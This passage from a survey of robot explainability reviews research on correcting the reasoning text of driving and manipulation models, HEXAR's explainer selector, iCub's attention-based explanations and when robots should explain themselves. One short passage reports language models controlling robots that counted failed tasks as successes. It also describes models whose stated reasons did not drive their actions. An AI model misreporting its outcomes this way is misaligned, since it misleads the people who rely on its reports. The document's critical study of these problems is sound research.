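Here v(w) is the log-odds of a correct text if token w comes next, v̄ is the average of v over the ten tokens, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there are only two candidates, "green" at 70% and "yellow" at 30%. TRUST estimates a 50% chance of a correct text after "green" (log-odds 0) and 55% after "yellow" (log-odds 0.2). With β = 15, the value used for driving, the correction multiplies the weight of "yellow" by 4.5 and divides that of "green" by 4.5, so this small difference in the estimates raises the probability of "yellow" from 30% to 90%.

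In a test on 730 reasoning texts from Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST raised the share that were correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76% of the wrong texts but introduced errors into about 6% of the right ones. On 100 scenes, a second, stricter AI judge rated 67.8% of the texts correct before TRUST and 79.5% after.

In one scene, correcting Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning changed how it planned to drive. The model was approaching a junction to turn left and wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight ahead was green. That light was green, but the one for its own turn was a yellow arrow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced the text with one that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop at the line, the model planned to brake. They sampled six paths with each text. The best path's average distance from the recorded drive fell from 8.83 metres with the original text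 to 2.02 metres with the corrected one.

Only the text had changed, so it must have caused the difference. The original sentence was a bad reason to accelerate, but it was at least part of why the vehicle did. A safety driver who read it in time could have spotted the mistake from the words alone.

The team then let the model drive through 888 simulated clips with and without TRUST. They also looked separately at 300 hard clips, where the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. Collisions on the hard clips fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, a reduction of 30.4%, but the change over all 888 clips was small enough to be chance. The percentages correspond to a fall from 46 to 32 collisions on the hard clips and a rise from 98 to 104 on the other 588. The benefit, if it is real, is therefore limited to situations that the model handles badly.

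Clips chosen for bad driving will tend to go better on any second attempt, which could make a correction look effective when it isn't. Another method in the same study helps rule this out. It had the model write four texts and used the one TRUST rated highest, but it had as many collisions on the hard clips as the uncorrected model.

With TRUST, the car may have hit fewer things partly because the model wrote "slow down" more often, whether or not its stated reason was right. The number of statements about braking on the hard clips rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car exceeded the recorded driver's speed by less. Karnik and colleagues could test this by inserting the same number of braking statements at random moments.

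### An arm that ignores its corrected text

DeepThinkVLA writes out its reasoning before every run of ten movement commands. In one attempt, it wrote that the arm was grasping the cream cheese and should now place it in the bowl, but the gripper was still empty. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this text with one saying that the arm was approaching the box and should pick it up, the planned movement hardly changed.

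TRUST raised the share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices from 68.8% to 85.9%. But the success rate over 1,509 simulated attempts fell from 78.9% to 78.3%, because the correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the text in 100 attempts with other versions, some of them deliberately wrong.

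| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct description and plan | 89% |
| Opposite claims about what it is holding | 87% |
| Opposite actions, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though with 100 attempts the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points. Even so, a robot that followed its text should do much worse when the text calls for the opposite action. The text had some effect on the movements, as the gripper commands changed in about a fifth to a quarter of the edited cases, but the changes didn't follow the text's meaning. DeepThinkVLA resembles ORION in this respect.

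The gripper's movements support the same conclusion. When the text called for grasping or releasing, the fingers moved as stated in 9% of cases, moved the opposite way in 15% and stayed within two millimetres in 76%. Staying still does not always contradict the text, because an arm may need more than ten steps to reach the object it is going to grasp. It is harder to explain by such a delay why the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened after the model wrote "release".

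DeepThinkVLA had also gone through reinforcement learning meant to tie its actions to its reasoning, so such training does not guarantee that the two are linked. With TRUST, the robot would report more accurately what its gripper is holding, but this would not help a person understand why the arm moved.

### Choosing movements that fit the text

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) changes how the robot chooses its movements, but not the text it writes. The robot, a version of π0 that writes plans, may reach for the cream cheese after writing that it will pick up the soup. To prevent such mismatches, it generates ten candidate movements for the same plan, and the result of each is simulated. GPT-4o then compares pictures of the results with the plan, and the robot carries out the first candidate whose result matches.

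| Simulated tasks | π0 without text | With a written plan | With a plan and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| New camera angle and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |

Wu and colleagues call a mismatch between the plan and the result a lack of faithfulness, but Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently. A robot that always does what it has written may still have moved for other reasons. The selection step does give the text a definite influence, because a different plan would make GPT-4o accept different movements. If the robot saved the rejected candidates, an engineer could also look up what else it might have done and why it didn't, a record few VLAs can provide. Selection can't help if none of the ten candidates fits the plan.

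The method also depends on predicting results accurately. In these experiments the robot was simulated, and the predictions came from exact copies of the simulator. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room, and mistakes in either could lead it to approve the wrong movement.

### What the extra seconds cost

With TRUST, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.27 seconds per step on a data-centre chip, 81% longer than the 1.25 seconds the uncorrected model needed. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 32 metres in 2.27 seconds, compared with about 17 metres in 1.25 seconds. A simulator can pause while the model computes, but a car on a road would have to keep following its previous path. That path extends 6.4 seconds ahead, which is long enough to cover the delay, but it would not account for a cyclist who appeared just after the last picture.

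Models that reason in text can respond quickly. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds from input to path in road tests, in which time a car at the same speed travels about 1.4 metres. Most of TRUST's added time goes into scoring alternative tokens, and a car could skip this step by using TRUST only to raise an alarm. For every 100 texts, TRUST would flag about 29, of which 21 would be wrong, and it would miss 3 other wrong ones. The car could respond to an alarm by slowing down, or by not showing the passenger a reason that is probably false.

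A robot arm can usually pause to reason before it acts, though people may not enjoy working with one that does. DeepThinkVLA with TRUST took 4.4 seconds for each run of ten commands. Wu and colleagues' robot averaged only 0.15 seconds per step with one candidate and 0.35 with ten, because GPT-4o ran in the background. Each GPT-4o answer still took 7 to 10 seconds, and a person might move an object before it arrived.

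## A home robot that chooses which of its modules should explain

A reasoning VLA writes one text for everything it does. A robot built from separate modules may need a different kind of explanation for each module, and a person who asks "Why did you not go to the kitchen?" can't know which module was responsible. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each module of a home robot a specialised explainer and adds a selector that decides which explainer should answer.

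The robot is a wheeled TIAGo. A task planner turns each request into a sequence of skills, such as driving to a room or asking someone for help.

| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and the status of each step |
| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation log, along with examples of typical faults |
| Asking a person for help | A program searches a causal model of the skill for a change that would have led to success |
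| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that an utterance ran out of time |
| Pizza recommendation | LIME, a general post-hoc method, ranks ingredients by their influence on the choice |

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a person asks for a coffee from the kitchen while the robot is plugged into its charger. The planner plans to drive to the kitchen first, but the robot stays where it is, and the person asks why.

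The selector first fetches the latest plan and the status of each skill. Navigation has failed, so the selector picks the navigation explainer without having to interpret the question. It gives the explainer the task and the period when the robot attempted it. The explainer removes repetitive lines from the navigation log and gives the rest to a language model together with the question. In the experiment, the resulting answer was "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation."

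If no skill has failed and the plan is valid, a language model uses the wording of the question to choose the explainer. For example, this happens when somebody asks why a successful drive took so long.

### Testing the selector

Love and colleagues staged 20 situations in a studio apartment. In some, obstacles blocked the robot or a person refused to help. In others, the researchers changed a setting or inserted a faulty plan by hand. They ran three versions of each situation and asked three questions about each run, for a total of 180 questions.

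The researchers compared HEXAR with two alternatives that had the same information: a single language model that read all the logs, and a system in which all five explainers answered and a language model merged their answers. Every language model in the test was phi4, which has 14 billion parameters and can run on a home computer. Three of the researchers marked the answers without knowing which system had produced them. An answer counted as accurate if it named the root cause and contained nothing false.

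| System | Named the root cause | Contained something false | Accurate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.73 s |
| One language model | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.86 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.05 s |

The merged answers usually contained the right cause but often added a false one. In the charger case, the merged answer correctly mentioned charging but also included the false claim that the plan had left out the kitchen. An explainer can report a fault even when its module worked properly, so it helps not to run the explainers for those modules.

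The selector chose correctly in 179 of the 180 cases. It made its one mistake when the plan didn't include driving to the living room and the person asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector picked the navigation explainer, which had nothing to explain because the robot had never tried to go there.

HEXAR's lead comes largely from one skill, asking for help. The single language model had trouble with this skill, for which HEXAR uses a causal search, but was competitive on the other four modules. Eight of the 20 situations involve asking for help, so a different mix could have produced a smaller gap.

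The test also suited the selector because each situation had one fault in one module. In a home, a module often fails because of an error in another. If the planner sends the robot to a locked room, navigation fails, and HEXAR's rule picks the navigation explainer, which can report the locked door but not the bad plan. Love and colleagues acknowledge that their explainers depended little on one another.

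In this test, the "root cause" goes no further than the module's output. For an incomplete plan, an explanation only had to report that a step was missing. The researchers had written the faulty plans themselves, so there was no reason inside the planner to find. HEXAR could include an explainer for NICO's object detector, but someone would first have to build one that is faithful to the network.

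### A network with explanations built in

In *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation*, Bečková, Pócoš and colleagues (2025) built such a network for iCub, another child-sized humanoid. During a conversation with two people, iCub has to work out whether a speaker is addressing the robot, somebody on the left or somebody on the right. The network uses ten successive pictures of the speaker's face, each with 54 numbers describing the speaker's posture.

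At three points the network calculates weights that it needs for its own answer, and the robot turns these into explanations. The first set of weights comes from attention between patches of the face picture, which a screen shows as a heatmap. The second set combines the face (f) with the posture (p) at each moment:

r = s_f · f + s_p · p, with s_f + s_p = 1

If s_f is 0.6 and s_p is 0.4, the screen shows the face larger than the posture. The third set contains the weights for the ten moments, which average 0.1. If a group of neighbouring moments exceeds this average by more than a chosen threshold, iCub can say that the beginning, middle or end of the remark mattered most.

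The robot gets all this without running the network again and with almost no loss of accuracy. The explainable network had an F1 score of 79.4%, compared with 79.5% for a version without these parts and 75.0% for the best earlier network.

The weights hardly vary. The face and the posture each get a weight of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the screen nearly always shows them as equally important. The weights of the ten moments have a standard deviation of 0.0055. Bečková and colleagues found that the spoken sentences matched human expectations when the threshold was above 0.02, which requires an average weight above 0.12. For a single moment, that is almost four standard deviations above the mean. With a lower threshold, iCub would sometimes describe noise in the weights.

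Inputs with equal weights can also have unequal influence. If the numbers in p are ten times as large as those in f, the posture dominates the sum even when both weights are 0.5, and later layers may not use part of the sum. An engineer could test the posture's influence by swapping in the posture from another moment and checking whether the network's output changes. Bečková and colleagues judged their explanations mainly through a user study, which can't show how much each input influenced the output.

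Researchers also ran the network live, acting out scenes with iCub in a home, a shopping mall and a restaurant. They spoke 122 utterances in all. An experimenter told the robot where each voice came from, and the rest ran automatically. The network's final answers had an F1 score of 80.6%, which rose to 86% when a second module corrected some of them.

The second module stores where people are. If the network answers "left" and nobody is there, the robot concludes that the speaker was addressing it. This check corrected seven of the network's 24 errors. In these cases iCub replied because the place on the left was empty, and it can explain the correction aloud. It would be false for iCub to give the speaker's posture as the reason, since the posture had led the network to answer "left".

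### Language models that answer from logs

Two of HEXAR's explainers, and the single-model alternative, rely on a language model that reads records of what the robot did. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) tested how well such a model finds causes in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*. A simulated robot led a user through a memory exercise, following a 33-node tree of written rules. The researchers ran the exercise with a typical user, then changed one attribute, such as the user's memory, and ran it again. At the first point where the robot behaved differently, they asked why. The changed attribute had to be a cause, so a good explanation should include it.

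The language models received a description of the rules, the causal links between variables and the complete record of the run. The alternative was a causal search, which changes one recorded value at a time and reruns the rules to check whether the decision changes.

| Method | Found the changed attribute | Answers citing a variable that doesn't exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | none | 0.5 s |
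| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

Both language models are small and date from around the beginning of 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The comparison also slightly favors the causal search, which returned ten reasons on average and up to 37, and succeeded if the changed attribute was anywhere among them. That can be more reasons than a person at the table would listen to. Unlike the language models' reasons, though, each one had passed a test.

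A better language model would not solve the problem for a neural module, because the log doesn't record what caused the module's output. Suppose NICO's log contains the request "lemon" and a detection of a peach with a score of 0.93. A language model could answer, "I didn't pick up the lemon because I took it for a peach, since both are round and yellow." The log supports the first half of this answer, but the explanation about shape and color is a guess about how the detector reached its result, based on general facts about fruit, and the answer doesn't mark it as a guess.

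Even the recorded half can be wrong if the language model also controls the robot. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that every model that failed a task in its trials sometimes counted a failure as a success, and DeepSeek V3.1 did so in every trial. A robot should therefore take the outcome from its sensors, for example by checking whether the gripper is holding anything.

One remedy is to have the language model word the explanation but take its facts from another source. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos and Ahsan, 2026), a logical reasoner compares events to identify the unusual ones, and a language model turns the result into a short answer. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the language model a simplified representation of a policy's behaviour, which greatly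 reduced invented statements. But that representation is based only on what the policy does in each situation. Like Rudin's imitation of the reoffending program, it can describe the behaviour well and still give the wrong reason for it.

### When to speak and how much to say

A robot that explained every step would soon annoy people. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. With each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds that a person wanted an explanation were 3.3 times as high. If half of the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would at the next level up.

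They turned this into a rule that a robot can apply while it works. For each action, the robot keeps a list of actions that people expect to follow it. If its next action isn't on the list, it explains that action and adds it to the list, so it won't explain the same step twice. The rule takes little computation but can miss surprising actions. If the list only records that "reach" follows "look", NICO would reach for a peach instead of a lemon without explaining why.

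The participants also rated six kinds of explanation from 1 to 5. An explanation that gave the deciding circumstance, for instance that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full, scored 4.4. Adding an unnecessary next step lowered this to 4.1, and listing many of the robot's beliefs lowered it to 3.9. Naming only the overall goal scored 1.6.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) used contrastive questions to keep answers short. In one example, a software agent takes its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you take your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague was out of the office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the person instead asks why it didn't take a colleague's card, the answer needs only two of those parts: the agent's own card was available, and it prefers to use that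 one. Winikoff found some evidence that people in a study preferred the shorter answers. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none.

These are mostly ratings, which don't always match performance. *When May I Help You?* (2026) compared a robot that offered help with puzzles unprompted with one that waited to be asked. Among people with experience of robots, those whose robot offered help solved one puzzle in 247 seconds on average, compared with 599 seconds for those whose robot waited. Yet they rated the robot that waited as more intelligent. This evidence covers only one puzzle and 36 people. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) found that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more, whichever explanations they received. A fluent but false explanation could raise both satisfaction and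 trust.

In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used an online game to test whether people could act on a robot's written requests for help, such as a request to connect two of its parts. Some participants could also see the names of parts and rooms or a guide to the controls. They succeeded in 76.2% of attempts, compared with 47.9% for participants without this information. In a separate test with requests written by language models, the figures were 73.9% and 57.5%.

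In the repair task, uninformed people did better when a request described a part's shape or colour as well as naming it. This suggests that NICO should say "the yellow thing on the left" rather than "object 3".

People can also use information they get before the robot starts. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 112 people online real results from robot models, including OpenVLA. Before each task, participants received different combinations of a success rate and a likely failure, such as picking up the wrong bottle. Each kind of information made them feel better able to predict the outcome, and success rates had the larger effect. This result measures how well informed people felt, not how often they were right.

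### Voice, face or screen

iCub explains itself in three ways. It speaks, it changes the lights in its face, and a large screen behind it shows heatmaps and the state of its modules. Bečková and colleagues showed a video of this to 60 people, who rated each channel from 1 to 7.

| Channel | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 5.26 | 5.04 | 2.80 |
| Face | 4.30 | 4.38 | 2.63 |
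| Screen | 5.03 | 4.74 | 3.28 |

Speech was clearly more satisfying and more useful than the face lights, whose code is hard to guess. The eyebrows show a direction, the colour shows iCub's role in the conversation, and a smile means that the network's confidence is above 80%. The screen was more intrusive than the face. However, the participants watched the conversation on video instead of taking part in it, and the video enlarged both the face and the screen. The study also didn't test whether they could predict whom iCub would turn to next.

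In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a study of a robot that fetches medical items, 63.9% of participants preferred the robot to say openly what had gone wrong when it failed, and this preference didn't depend much on the type of failure. During a movement, when speech may be too slow, a visual signal can be more practical. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) reports that visual cues to a robot's intentions made handovers more efficient and the robot more predictable. Repetition is a risk however the robot communicates. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), people enjoyed a robot more when it volunteered what it could do, but hearing this in every interaction may have put them off later.

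### Taking a correction

An explanation can also help a person teach the robot. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied an arm that learns to carry a mug of coffee from people who guide it by hand. It has to learn how much weight to give four goals: keeping the mug upright, staying low over the table, and keeping away from a laptop and from people. Distance to the laptop, for example, varies little between demonstrations if the teacher pays attention to it. If it varies widely, the arm can't tell whether the teacher forgot about the laptop or doesn't care about it, so it says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

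Twelve people taught the arm under three conditions: after receiving this sentence, after watching the arm's attempt, and with no guidance. The score for what the arm had learned, from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 after the sentence but fell by 0.016 after the attempt and by 0.018 without guidance.

These small differences depend on how the arm used the new demonstrations. In the condition with the sentence, the learning program treated them as informative mainly about the laptop, because the person had been thinking about it. Without this adjustment, the score fell by 0.017 in that condition too. When the researchers made the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from the arm having information about what the demonstration was about. The sentence didn't reduce people's workload, and they liked watching the attempt just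 as much as getting the sentence. The sentence also always named the right property. A wrong explanation would have directed the teacher's attention to the wrong thing.

This arm can use a correction because its goals are a short list of named properties. A VLA has no such list, and earlier tests showed that it may not follow a spoken correction at all. NICO can use a correction for the current task. If a person says, "The yellow thing on the left is the lemon", the control program can relabel that object and finish the task. The detector stays the same until someone retrains it, so NICO should not promise to recognise lemons from now on.

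### What to compute during the movement

The parts of an explanation can be ready at different times, but the robot must save some information immediately or lose it.

| Time | What the robot computes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the task | Saves sensor inputs, messages between modules and any random starting numbers | Makes later tests possible |
| During a movement | Reads values that its networks already produce, such as labels and confidences | A light or a short warning |
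| When someone asks | Runs one explainer, or runs a module again with one change | A spoken answer within a few seconds |
| After the task | Edits saved pictures and tests many possible causes | Repair or an accident investigation |

HEXAR covers the third row. It takes an average of 1.73 seconds to respond, which is acceptable in conversation but too slow for a warning about a moving arm. Its explainers can use only what the modules recorded, so engineers have to decide what to save before they know what people will ask.

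Saving a neural module's inputs takes much less space than saving its activations. At ten pictures a second and one byte per colour value, the pictures for NICO's grasping network take up 8.6 megabytes a minute, while its activations, at four bytes each, take up about 675 megabytes. To recompute the activations from the saved pictures, engineers also need the exact version of the network that was running.
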